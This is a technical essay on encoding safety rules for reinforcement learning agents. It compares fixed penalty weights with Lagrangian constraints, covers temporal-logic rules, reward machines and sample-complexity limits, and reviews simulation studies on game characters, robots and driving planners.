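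Without random choices, the right solution may not even tie for best under a fixed penalty. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally. In their example, the task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. We can read cos x as lost performance and sin x as harm. With ε = 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where the loss is 0.87 and the harm is 0.5.

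A designer who uses a penalty minimises cos x + c·sin x, the loss plus a fixed c times the harm. This sum is concave between x = 0, where it equals 1, and x = π/2, where it equals c, so its minimum is always at one of these ends. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where harm is twice the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, where there is no harm but the loss is at its maximum. At c = 1 both ends have a sum of 1, which is lower than the 1.37 at the right answer.

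Tossing a coin between the two ends gives an average loss of 0.5 and an average harm of 0.5, which is better than a loss of 0.87 at the same harm. In a constrained MDP, randomised policies fill such gaps, so the right policy always ties for best at some penalty weight. The concave example matters in reinforcement learning mainly when a company insists on deterministic behaviour, or when its neural network cannot represent the necessary mixture.

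### Adjusting the weight during training

The usual way to train an agent under a limit is to let the weight change. After each round of training or operation, the algorithm measures the harm and updates the weight, now called a Lagrange multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured harm − d))

The step size η sets how quickly the multiplier reacts. It rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls while harm is below it.

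Suppose that in the road example η is 0.44, λ starts at 0, and the agent always adopts the best policy for the current λ. When the agent crosses, harm is 0.5 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.22. When it stays, harm is 0.25 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.11. The agent crosses for five rounds, until λ reaches 1.10, and then stays. λ then cycles through 0.99, 1.21 and 1.10, and the agent crosses in one round out of three. Its average harm over each cycle is 0.25 and its average reward is 0.5, the same as for the best permitted policy.

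No single value of λ achieved this. The multiplier works here because it keeps moving back and forth across 1, and the average over many rounds meets the limit even though no individual round has the right policy. An engineer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets a vehicle that either always crosses or never does.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this. If some policy stays strictly within all the limits and the agent always finds the best policy for the current multipliers, then the long-run averages over a run meet the limits with probability one. The average reward also comes within a small margin of the best possible, and the margin shrinks with the step size. Because the guarantee applies to the run rather than to any one policy, they propose to keep updating the multipliers after deployment. They include the multipliers in the state and train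 one policy that can act well for any multiplier values.

This also partly answers the objection to randomness. The vehicle crosses when the multiplier is below 1, and an investigator could use the record of past crossings to check why it was below 1. However, the guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it concerns long-run averages and so would permit the five rounds of crossing at the start, and because no one can be sure that a neural network has found the best policy for every value of the multipliers.

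Another approach is to change a randomised policy in small steps, along with the multiplier, so that it settles at the right probability. According to Szepesvári, whether this works depends on which of the two changes faster. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the policy converged when the multiplier changed faster and swung between its extremes when the policy changed faster. Szepesvári observes that nearly all papers that train at two speeds have the policy change faster, and had not seen a complete proof for the case where the multiplier does. Plain updates do not converge on the concave example, but Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer at every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8, after damping the multiplier's movements.

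A multiplier also reacts late, because it rises only after harm has occurred. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe how this makes the agent behave unsafely while the multiplier is small and too cautiously once it has grown large. Their algorithm adds a correction that applies only during a violation. The delay matters mainly when the agent learns, or keeps updating its multipliers, on a real road rather than in a simulator.

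With Lagrangian training, the designer does not have to search for λ, but the specification is no longer reward-only, because someone has to state the limit d and measure harm separately from reward. Ramirez and colleagues count this as an advantage, because anyone can compare the measured harm with the stated limit. Raising the limit openly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes it, but can pass for routine tuning. They accept that penalties may suit mere preferences better, and that a model which meets a limit on its training data may still exceed it on new data. Penalties do not prevent harm from rising on new data either.

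### Whether limits on average harm are coherent preferences

Limits on average harm violate two of the axioms behind the reward hypothesis, independence and continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this with an environment in which two actions lead to four possible histories. The road-crossing example gives the same result with simpler numbers. The limit is still 0.25, and we assume that the designer prefers any gamble within the limit to any gamble beyond it, and otherwise prefers more reward.

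| Gamble | Expected reward | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: stay on the left | 0 | 0 |
| B: cross | 1 | 1 |
| C: start on the right | 1 | 0 |
| 20% A, 80% C | 0.8 | 0 |
| 20% B, 80% C | 1 | 0.2 |
| G: 25% B, 75% C | 1 | 0.25 |

The designer prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. When each is mixed with an 80% chance of C, the designer prefers the mixture containing B, because that mixture is within the limit and earns more reward. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

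Continuity fails at the limit itself. The designer prefers G to A and A to B, so continuity requires some mixture of G and B to be exactly as good as A. But G already has all the harm that the limit permits, so adding any chance of B, even one in a billion, makes it worse than A. No mixture of the two is therefore exactly as good as A.

Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is "limiting" for problems with constraints of this kind. Bowling and colleagues conclude instead that constrained MDPs do not always fit their notion of a goal. The objection that preferences which break the axioms are irrational also has some force here, because the designer's verdict on crossing depends on how many other runs start on the right, even though that number does not affect how dangerous crossing is.

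That complaint is fair if the limit is only a rough measure of how bad a crossing is, because the company could then set a penalty for each crossing and drop the limit. It is less convincing if the total matters in itself. A factory with an annual emissions permit may run its dirtiest process only if the rest of the year was clean, and nobody calls the permit irrational for that. The 1% rule for the lane works the same way. The vehicle may leave the lane in a street full of parked vans because it stays inside the lane elsewhere.

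### When a large enough penalty works

None of this applies if the limit is zero and the agent can meet it. Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) that a single reward is then sufficient. They consider deterministic systems that start in a state from which failure can be avoided forever. A car moving at 20 metres per second towards a wall five metres away does not meet this condition, even though it has not crashed yet. For systems that do, a large enough finite penalty on failure makes every optimal controller safe and as good at the original task as any safe controller can be.

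For a finite MDP with chance events, the earlier bound on the collision penalty extends to violations that can happen many times in one run. Let J_max and J_min be the highest and lowest expected returns of any deterministic policy before penalties, and let c be the smallest expected total of violations among the deterministic policies that ever commit one. Assume that at least one policy never does. After subtracting λ for each violation,

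a policy without violations has a return of at least J_min

a policy with violations has a return of at most J_max − λc

Every policy without violations therefore beats every policy with them as soon as

λ > (J_max − J_min) / c

The penalty weight λ is large enough to enforce the limit on harm if it exceeds the largest difference in reward divided by the smallest positive expected violation. In the road example, both quantities are 0.75, so any λ above 1 enforces "never cross".

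A limit of zero avoids the earlier problem because it amounts to removing certain actions from certain states. The result is an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic optimal policy. Massiani and colleagues make a similar observation about the set of states from which failure is avoidable. A limit of 0.25 does not remove any action completely, so this argument does not apply to it.

This is a strong defence of using a single reward. If the agent can always obey a prohibition, such as a speed limit or a stop sign, then a suitable reward exists as long as the state records what the rule refers to. That removes the first difficulty but not the second, because the designer still does not know c.

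Suppose that the delivery vehicle's policies differ in return by up to 3,000 points, and that one of them takes a blind corner slightly too fast and hits someone once in ten million trips. The penalty then has to exceed 30 billion points. The designer would have to simulate about 30 million trips with that policy to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such collision, and some other policy may cause collisions still more rarely. Calculating c exactly requires the transition probabilities, and designers usually turn to reinforcement learning because they don't know them. Discounting increases the required penalty further. At γ = 0.99, a crash 500 steps after the mistake that made it unavoidable counts for less than 1% of its penalty, so the penalty must be about 150 times larger.

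Massiani and colleagues agree that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. A designer could instead choose a very large penalty, which also works in theory, but they warn that this can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems in practice. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be the best choice.

The proof also requires that some policy never violates the rule. Only a vehicle that stays in the depot avoids all collisions, so a company that wants to make deliveries has to accept some limit above zero, and fixed weights cannot reliably reproduce that kind of limit.

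### Averages, states and single runs

If the limit d is above zero, the designer must also choose which quantity should stay below it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven options, two of which are special cases of others. The remaining five correspond to different versions of the lane rule, which allows 30 steps outside the lane on a five-minute trip of 3,000 steps.

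| Kind of limit | Version of the lane rule |
| --- | --- |
| Average total per run | Trips average at most 30 steps outside the lane |
| Chance of any violation in a run | At most 5% of trips leave the lane at all |
| Average at each time step | At any given step, at most 1% of trips are outside the lane |
| Total in every run | No trip has more than 30 steps outside the lane |
| Every step of every run | The vehicle is never further outside the lane than the road at that point allows |

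Standard constrained MDPs use the first kind. A policy that spends 30 steps outside the lane on every trip can have the same average as one that keeps to the lane on 99 trips and drives the whole of the hundredth on the wrong side of the road. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) criticise constrained MDPs for allowing this combination of rare catastrophes and frequent overcaution. The monitoring drone example has the same weakness. If the drone picks one of the two regions by coin toss at the start of each run and stays there, each region is watched half of the time on average, but one region goes unwatched in every run.

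Moghimi and Ávila Pires propose limiting the average excess over a budget instead of the average total. If the budget is 30 steps outside the lane, a trip with 20 has an excess of 0, not −10, so it cannot make up for a trip with 40. In a simulated car task, an agent with an ordinary average limit kept its mean cost just under the budget, but individual trips often exceeded it, sometimes reaching more than double the budget. With a limit on the excess, the average excess was almost zero and the agent lost relatively little reward. An agent has to track its costs so far to follow such a rule, so Moghimi and Ávila Pires add a running total to the state.

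A limit on average harm can also allow a high risk in places that the agent rarely visits. If the vehicle enters a certain narrow street on one trip in 10,000 and has a 20% chance of hitting someone there, this adds only 0.00002 collisions per trip to the average, well within a limit of 0.0001. In *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), some of whom work at the self-driving company Nuro, therefore require the expected number of future violations to stay below d from every situation that the agent can reach. Banning risky states outright would be simpler, but they point out that a vehicle might then never enter a narrow passage where it has to negotiate with oncoming traffic, even if it could do so safely.

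Their rule needs a separate multiplier for every combination of state and action. There are far too many to adjust one by one, so their algorithm estimates them from predicted risk. Training therefore pushes toward the limit but doesn't guarantee that it is met. In one of their two simulated tasks, collisions fell by only a third.

A stricter limit is sometimes easier to express in a reward. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on the total harm in every run is equivalent to a limit at every step, if the state includes how much of the budget is left. "No trip has more than 30 steps outside the lane" then becomes a prohibition on driving outside the lane once the 30 steps are used up. A large enough finite penalty will enforce this prohibition if the vehicle can always obey it. "At most 5% of trips leave the lane" sounds more lenient, but it limits an average over trips, and the best policy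 may again have to leave the lane at random.

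## Proofs about rules on sequences of events

The stop-sign rule concerns the order of events. Engineers can state such rules exactly in temporal logic, a formal language that computer scientists first used to check whether systems work as intended. To train an agent on a rule, engineers usually translate the rule into a reward. The best policy for that reward may not be the one most likely to obey the rule, depending on how the agent adds up its rewards.

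### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run as an endless sequence of steps. At each step, simple statements such as "the vehicle is crossing the line" are either true or false. A formula combines these statements using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), plus four operators about time:

- G φ: φ is true now and at every later step.
- F φ: φ is true now or at some later step.
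- X φ: φ is true at the next step.
- φ U ψ: φ stays true until ψ becomes true, which must happen eventually.

Three of the delivery vehicle's rules then look like this:

| Rule | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Never hit a person | G ¬hit |
| Stop at a stop sign before entering the junction | G (sign → (¬enter U stopped)) |
| Do not cross a double solid line, except to avoid a collision | G (¬collision_ahead → ¬cross) |

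Here "sign" is true only at the step when the vehicle first nears a stop sign, and "stopped" is true when it stands still at the line. If "sign" stayed true while the vehicle pulled away, the formula would require it to stop again.

The double-line formula follows a pattern from *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* by Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020). They write German rules for dual carriageways as "always, if the premise holds, then the conclusion holds", and add each legal exception to the premise with a "not" in front. The duty to keep right, for example, has exceptions for dense traffic and built-up areas. Exceptions can also be combined with "until", as in a rule from *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023) for turning right where no sign forbids turning on red. The vehicle must stand still until the light is green, or until it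 is red and the way ahead is clear.

Unlike the 20-point penalty, the formula forbids crossing the line to overtake, however much time that would save. But someone still has to define when a collision is "ahead", and the law is often vague about such terms. Esterle and colleagues found no usable legal threshold for "dense" traffic, and they took the minimum speed difference for overtaking, 10 km/h, from court rulings about trucks. They also found that the German rules on right of way and on merging in turn contradict each other. In *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, Schwammberger and Alves (2021) work with the British rule that a driver must stop at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap. LTL can express the waiting, but it can only represent "safe gap" as true or false, so they add a logic of space to define it.

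### From a formula to a reward machine

A computer can translate any LTL formula into an automaton, which has a finite number of memory states and moves between them as events occur. The automaton for the stop-sign rule needs three states.

| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | Vehicle approaches a stop sign | Must stop | 0 |
| Must stop | Vehicle stands still at the line | Free | 0 |
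| Must stop | Vehicle enters the junction | Broken | −50 |
| Broken | Anything | Broken | 0 |

The first three columns describe the automaton, and the fourth turns it into a reward machine. To penalise every missed sign, a designer can send the machine from "Must stop" back to "Free" instead of to "Broken".

The learning algorithm treats the vehicle's state and the machine's memory state as one combined state. In this larger MDP the reward is Markov, so ordinary algorithms work. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) point out in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that nobody has to construct the larger MDP in advance, because a program can update the two parts side by side during training.

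Reward machines can also handle exceptions that depend on earlier events. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game world in which the agent may not touch lava until it has collected wood and visited a workbench, where it could have built a bridge.

An automaton for endless runs also needs a condition on which states it visits infinitely often. The "until" in the stop-sign formula requires the vehicle to stop at the line eventually. A vehicle that parks forever just short of the line therefore violates the formula, although it never reaches "Broken" and never receives the −50. To match the formula, the automaton must accept only runs that visit "Free" infinitely often. Automata with such conditions define the ω-regular rules, which include everything LTL can express and more.

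### Why discounting can favour the worse route

Suppose a vehicle only has to reach its destination eventually. The designer gives +1 on arrival and sets γ = 0.99. A quick route succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the vehicle stuck for good. A slow route always succeeds in the end, but has only a 0.005 chance of finishing at each step, so it takes 200 steps on average. The discounted value v of the slow route satisfies

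v = 0.005 + 0.995 · 0.99 · v

which gives v = 0.005 / 0.01495 ≈ 0.33. The quick route is worth 0.9. The agent therefore takes the quick route and fails one time in ten, even though the slow route never fails.

A penalty for getting stuck helps only in some cases. With a penalty of 100, the quick route scores 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, and the agent takes the slow one. But if the quick route gets stuck only once in 1,000 trips, it scores 0.999 − 0.1 ≈ 0.9, and the agent takes it again.

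The designer could also raise the discount factor. At γ = 0.9995 the slow route is worth 0.91, just enough to win without any penalty. In general, if the quick route fails with probability f and the slow route finishes with probability q at each step, the slow route wins only if

1 − γ < q·f / ((1 − q)(1 − f))

For a failure probability of one in a million, the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), would have to be about 200 million steps, or 230 days of driving.

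*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no discounted reward avoids this problem in every environment. The proof uses an environment with four states. For any reward and any discount factor below 1, there are transition probabilities for which the policy that earns the most discounted reward is not the policy most likely to reach the goal. This holds even if the reward depends on the whole history.

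Their proof starts with transition probabilities under which one action reaches the goal at once and the other leads to a waiting state that the agent never leaves. A suitable reward must give the first action a higher return by some margin. Because of discounting, all the rewards after some step t add up to less than half of this margin. They then change the probabilities slightly, so that the first action has a tiny chance of failing for good, and the agent can move from the waiting state to the goal, but with a probability so small that it will almost certainly still be waiting at step t. Only the second action is now certain to reach the goal eventually. But almost nothing has changed up to step t, so the first action still has the higher return.

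The theorem also holds for "always avoid", which matters more for safety. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 1 point. One driving style has a 10% chance of a collision at the first step and none afterwards. A second has a 0.05% chance at every step, so it is certain to cause a collision eventually. At γ = 0.99, the expected penalties are 0.1 for the first style and about 0.048 for the second, so the agent prefers the second.

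These examples depend on chance. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that in a deterministic system, a route that arrives safely after N steps has a discounted value of γ^N, while a route that never arrives has a value of 0. Discounting therefore affects only the ranking of routes that arrive, favouring faster ones.

The theorem also requires a single reward that works for all transition probabilities. For any single finite MDP, Alur and colleagues cite a known construction whose best policy is also the most likely to obey a given LTL rule, as long as the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) uses a similar result, in which the expected return approaches the probability of obeying the rule as γ approaches 1. The required γ depends on the town's transition probabilities,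 so a suitable value exists but is unknown in advance, as with a large enough collision penalty. Choosing a very high γ to be safe can make learning harder, because most algorithms that learn discounted values become increasingly unstable as γ approaches 1, according to Kazemi, Perez and colleagues in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025).

### What average reward can and cannot repair

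Simply dropping the discount causes a different problem. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) describes an agent that can move to its goal at any step. Waiting one more step never reduces the probability of arriving eventually, so waiting and moving have the same value. An agent that chooses any action with the highest value may wait forever.

For simple rules, using the long-run average reward per step solves both problems. A reward machine gives 0 at each step before the vehicle arrives and 1 at each step afterwards. A finite delay doesn't affect the long-run average, so the quick route averages 0.9 and the slow route 1, which are their probabilities of arriving. For a prohibition, the machine gives 1 at each step until the first violation and 0 from then on. Alur and colleagues prove that these two machines work for all transition probabilities. The disadvantage is that the agent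 gets the same average whether the vehicle arrives in a minute or in a year.

Average reward has more trouble with rules that require something to happen again and again, such as a patrol drone returning to its charger (G F charger). Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine works for such a rule in all environments if its only input is whether the drone is at the charger. Any suitable machine must give a higher average to a drone that is always at the charger than to one that never is. But a drone that returns once every million steps gets almost the same average as one that never returns. If the drone that stays at the charger has a small chance of crashing at the start, it still gets a higher average than the one that rarely returns, although only the one that rarely returns is certain to obey the rule.

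They left open whether a machine that also takes the environment's states and actions into account could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can, for every ω-regular rule and without knowledge of the transition probabilities. The machine does need memory. Consider a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once:

(¬petrol) U (petrol ∧ X G ¬petrol)

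If the reward has no memory of past visits, a car that never visits the station has the same long-run average reward as one that visits once, because a single visit does not change the average. A reward machine can count the visits and give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

In the general construction, the machine records every transition the agent has experienced and uses this record to find groups of states where the agent could remain forever while obeying the rule. It gives a reward of 1 for each step in which the agent is in such a group and takes the actions assigned to it there, and 0 otherwise. If a new transition leads out of the group, the machine recalculates. A policy's average reward then never exceeds its probability of obeying the rule, and any policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of obeying the rule.

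The record makes the machine enormous. With ten environment states, four actions and three automaton states, there are 1,200 possible transitions and 2^1200 possible records. If the designer knows in advance which transitions can occur, the machine needs only about as many memory states as the automaton.

The same paper answers another question from Alur and colleagues by giving an algorithm that learns an optimal policy in the limit. The algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with discount factor γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3, …, each more accurately than the last. From some round onwards, every policy it produces is optimal, but nobody can tell when that round has been reached.

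In finite MDPs, a suitable reward exists for every LTL rule, provided that the reward has memory and the agent maximises average reward. But a vehicle's position and speed are continuous, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still describes guarantees for learning LTL rules in continuous spaces as an open problem.

Most average-reward algorithms also require that the agent can get from any state to any other. Adding an automaton can break this condition, because after a second visit to the petrol station the count can never return to one. Kazemi and colleagues preserve the condition by covering only rules that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, such as "return to the charger again and again". A single collision violates "never hit a person", so to fit the method that rule would have to become "from some point on, never hit a person",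 which allows collisions before that point. In their tests, the method reliably found the best policies in continuing tasks, including some where earlier methods failed.

### How much data a learner needs

Before putting a vehicle on the road, engineers want to know that its policy is probably close to the best after a stated number of trials. Computer scientists call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses two small numbers, ε and δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's chance of obeying the rule must be within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

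*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL rule has such a guarantee if and only if it is finitary, which means that a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run obeys it. For example, "stand still for the next two steps" is finitary. "Never hit a person" is not, because a collision can happen after any number of steps without one, and neither is "eventually arrive", because a vehicle that has not arrived yet still might.

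The idea behind their proof can be pictured as a room with two buttons. Each press of the good button opens a door to the goal with probability p, and each press of the bad one opens a trapdoor with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. In a second room the buttons are swapped, and the agent does not know which room it is in. Always pressing the good button is certain to lead to the goal, and always pressing the bad one is certain to lead to the trapdoor. Until a door opens, the agent can only guess. It sees nothing in N presses with probability (1 − p)^N, so to choose correctly with probability 1 − δ it needs at least

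N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For 90% confidence, this is about 1,600 presses if p is one in 1,000, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Without knowing p, nobody can say how many presses are enough. Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms on this problem with p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

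Discounted rewards have PAC guarantees. Perez and colleagues explain that a small change in the transition probabilities changes a discounted return only slightly. On an endless run, by contrast, raising the chance of a collision at each step from zero to one in a billion makes an eventual collision certain. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for "always avoid" or "eventually reach".

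This limit applies to every learning algorithm, whether or not it uses a reward. Replacing the reward with an LTL formula states the requirement correctly, but no finite sample can guarantee that the agent comes close to the best possible chance of meeting it. A guarantee is possible with a discounted reward, though it covers a quantity that may rank the policies wrongly. Engineers can still use the formula to check recorded drives, as Esterle and colleagues did with a public dataset, or to build a shield that blocks forbidden actions.

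### Missions that end

Because a delivery trip ends, much of the difficulty disappears. "No collision in the next 3,000 steps" is finitary, so it has a PAC guarantee. It can also be expressed as a simple reward of −1 for the first collision, without discounting. The expected return is then minus the probability of a collision, whatever the transition probabilities are. Yang and colleagues note that such rules are long in LTL, where "a holds for 100 steps" takes 100 terms, but that researchers have designed more compact languages for them.

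Discounting would bring back the earlier problem even on a short trip. The driving style with a 0.05% chance of a collision per step collides on 78% of 3,000-step trips, but at γ = 0.99 its expected penalty is less than half that of the style that collides on 10% of trips.

A policy can also satisfy a guarantee for one trip and still endanger the public. Suppose a flaw in the learned policy adds a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting someone at each step, or three in a million per trip. If ε is one in 1,000, the policy can have this flaw and still satisfy the guarantee. But 1,000 vehicles making 20 trips a day complete 7.3 million trips a year, so the flaw would cause about 22 collisions a year. The company therefore has to choose ε for the whole fleet, and a smaller ε requires many more samples.

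Rules with no time limit need a deadline, such as an hour to arrive, to become finitary. A deadline is natural and probably desirable for a delivery, but Kazemi and colleagues point out that other tasks, such as monitoring and industrial process control, have no natural end. A power grid operator could train an agent on one week at a time, but the agent would then gain nothing from leaving the grid in good condition for the following week.

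### Assumptions that restore guarantees

For systems that run indefinitely, engineers can regain a guarantee if they know more about the environment. Perez and colleagues use the "recurrence time" T. This is the number of steps after which a run has, with probability at least 1 − ε, entered a group of states that it will never leave and visited each of them twice. If T is known, the number of samples their algorithm needs grows only polynomially with T and the other quantities. If engineers know only the smallest non-zero transition probability p_min and the number of states |S|, they can calculate an upper bound:

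T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|)

With only ten states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 740 billion steps. The true T may be far smaller than this worst case, but the engineers would need other evidence to show that.

In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) present an algorithm that needs far fewer samples for rules that require something to happen infinitely often. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes 1/p + B/ε² samples for each combination of state and action, where B is an upper bound on the average time before a run settles into its long-run behaviour and p is a lower bound on certain non-zero transition probabilities. They prove that no algorithm can do much better. If the agent can never leave the target and forbidden states, learning to reach or avoid them takes only B/ε² samples.

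That last result can still require knowing small probabilities, because B can depend on them. In the room with two buttons, a door opens after 1/p presses on average, so B is at least 1/p. The algorithm also needs a simulator in which it can try any action in any state, including the dangerous ones.

Whether engineers can know p or B depends on the system. In a simulator, they can set the probabilities themselves, but the guarantee then covers only the simulator. On a real street, they might estimate how often a child runs out from behind a parked van, but they cannot rule out a rarer hazard.

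Yang and colleagues describe a more modest option, in which an algorithm runs for a fixed time and then reports the smallest ε it can prove. The reported ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing, but the engineer at least knows that.

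## Simulation experiments on penalty weights and constraints

If an agent can always obey a prohibition in a small, known environment, some penalty weight will enforce it. The proofs do not establish how many weights a designer will have to try to find it. Researchers have studied this in simulation by training agents with many different weights and comparing them with agents trained under explicit limits.

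### A search over 343 combinations of weights

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, worked on characters for video games. Their simulated character has to reach a green tile in an arena. It earns 1 point on arrival, plus a small shaping reward for getting closer. It must also look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The reward at each step is

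r' = r − w_look·(not looking) − w_lava·(in lava) − w_energy·(out of energy)

where r is the reward for the main task and each bracket equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise.

The researchers tried seven values for each penalty weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. For every combination of weights, they trained one agent for 3 million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes (single attempts at the task).

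| Requirements in the reward | Training runs | Agents that met them and did the task well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

All seven weights met the marker requirement because looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the tile. Lava interferes much more. The two successful pairs of weights were (0.1, 2) and (0.25, 1), where the second weight was 20 times and 4 times the first, respectively. The largest search used more than a billion simulated steps and produced no acceptable agent.

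This does not prove that no suitable weights exist for the three requirements. Neighbouring values on the grid differ by roughly a factor of two, and a good combination may lie between them. Results in reinforcement learning also vary with the random numbers used in training, so with one agent per combination, a good set of weights may have failed by chance. Longer training might have helped too. The experiment does show how quickly the number of training runs grows in an uninformed search as requirements are added. The same grid would need 2,401 runs for the delivery vehicle's five requirements, which leave four ratios to choose. Few engineers would search that way, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search strategy would reduce the work.

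### The same character under explicit limits

Their alternative is a Lagrangian method, which raises the weight on an event while it happens too often. Each cost is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, so the designer can take the limit directly from the requirement, such as "in lava at most 1% of the time". With other kinds of cost, choosing the limit can itself require experiments. Roy and colleagues mention earlier researchers who first had to train an agent without limits to learn what range of costs to expect.

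With one limit at a time, the character met the limit and solved the task within 3 million steps. The researchers then imposed five limits together, adding a speed limit and a rule to stay on the ground at least 60% of the time. After 10 million steps, the character met all five limits but failed the task entirely. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that it could hardly leave without breaking a limit.

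They solved this by adding a sixth limit, which required the character to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes. The character then met all six limits. It learned much faster when the multiplier for the sixth limit also scaled the reward for progress.

A second problem was that a multiplier could keep growing until training collapsed. This happened in a test that included an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, for the first 7.5 million steps before replacing it with a feasible one. Scaling the weights so that they always added up to 1 kept training stable. With these changes, the method also worked under four limits on a much larger map with buildings, tunnels and lava, although training took up to 50 million steps and the required success rate was 80%.

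The two methods were not tested under quite the same conditions. The character with five limits trained for more than three times as long as each agent in the grid search, and it had an explicit target for success. Preliminary experiments, which are not included in the count of training runs, also guided the choice of how often to update the multipliers. But even with several dozen extra runs, the Lagrangian method would have needed far fewer than the grid search, in which 343 runs failed.

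### Penalties that are too small or too large

If a penalty weight is too small, the agent ignores the rule, and if it is too large, the agent stops doing the task. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) describes both problems for robots that handle objects. With a low collision penalty, the robot learns unsafe movements, and with a high one, it avoids all contact, including the contact that the task requires.

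They tested the second case with a robot that has to press a button. After they sharply raised the collision penalty, an existing algorithm produced robots that never touched the button and earned returns near zero.

However, the raised penalty did not make the task impossible. Braun and colleagues also trained robots with their own method, which first searches over whole smooth movements and then uses the best ones as examples for learning. All of these robots pressed the button under the same raised penalty, so the first algorithm had failed to find a good policy that existed. A robot that starts with random movements probably bumps into things far more often than it presses a button, so it learns to keep away before it discovers that pressing the button is rewarded.

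Massiani and colleagues warned that very large penalties can cause this kind of exploration problem. A penalty can rank all finished policies correctly and still prevent the agent from finding the best one.

### Weights, hard rules and limits in driving

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier video game study, reports a comparison on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recorded driving scenes. A model takes in images and text and plans the vehicle's path for the next four seconds. The benchmark scores the path on progress, comfort and similar qualities, then multiplies that score by four pass-or-fail results, so a single failure makes it zero. The four requirements are no at-fault collision, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, and obeying traffic lights.

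The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates 16 paths for each scene. It subtracts the group's average reward from each path's reward, divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, and makes the paths with positive results more likely. The starting model had already learned to drive from recorded examples.

| Training method | Stays on drivable area | No at-fault collision | Progress | Overall score |
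| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 78.9% | 95.3% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights | 66.1% | 90.8% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Fixed weights chosen from the starting model's faults | 76.5% | 93.2% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Benchmark score as the reward | 80.0% | 89.7% | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Explicit limits | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

The models with fixed weights made more progress but left the road more often than before training. This happened even when staying on the drivable area had a weight of 0.8 and progress and comfort together had 0.05.

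The fourth row is the most surprising. The reward was the benchmark's own score, yet training on it lowered that score from 0.651 to 0.612. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication. If all 16 paths break some rule, they all score zero, and the algorithm learns nothing from the scene. A path that only clips the kerb scores no better than one that also hits a car. Treating the rules as absolute therefore removed most of the information the model needed to learn them. The test scenes were also harder than the training scenes, which may explain part of the drop.

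Explicit limits worked best, but the model did not meet them. They were set at 99% for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. In recorded scenes, the model left the drivable area about 7% of the time. In synthetic scenes that started from a bad position or heading, it stayed on the drivable area only 83% of the time and avoided at-fault collisions 85% of the time. A conventional rule-based planner, which had information the model lacked, stayed on the drivable area in 98.8% of recorded scenes.

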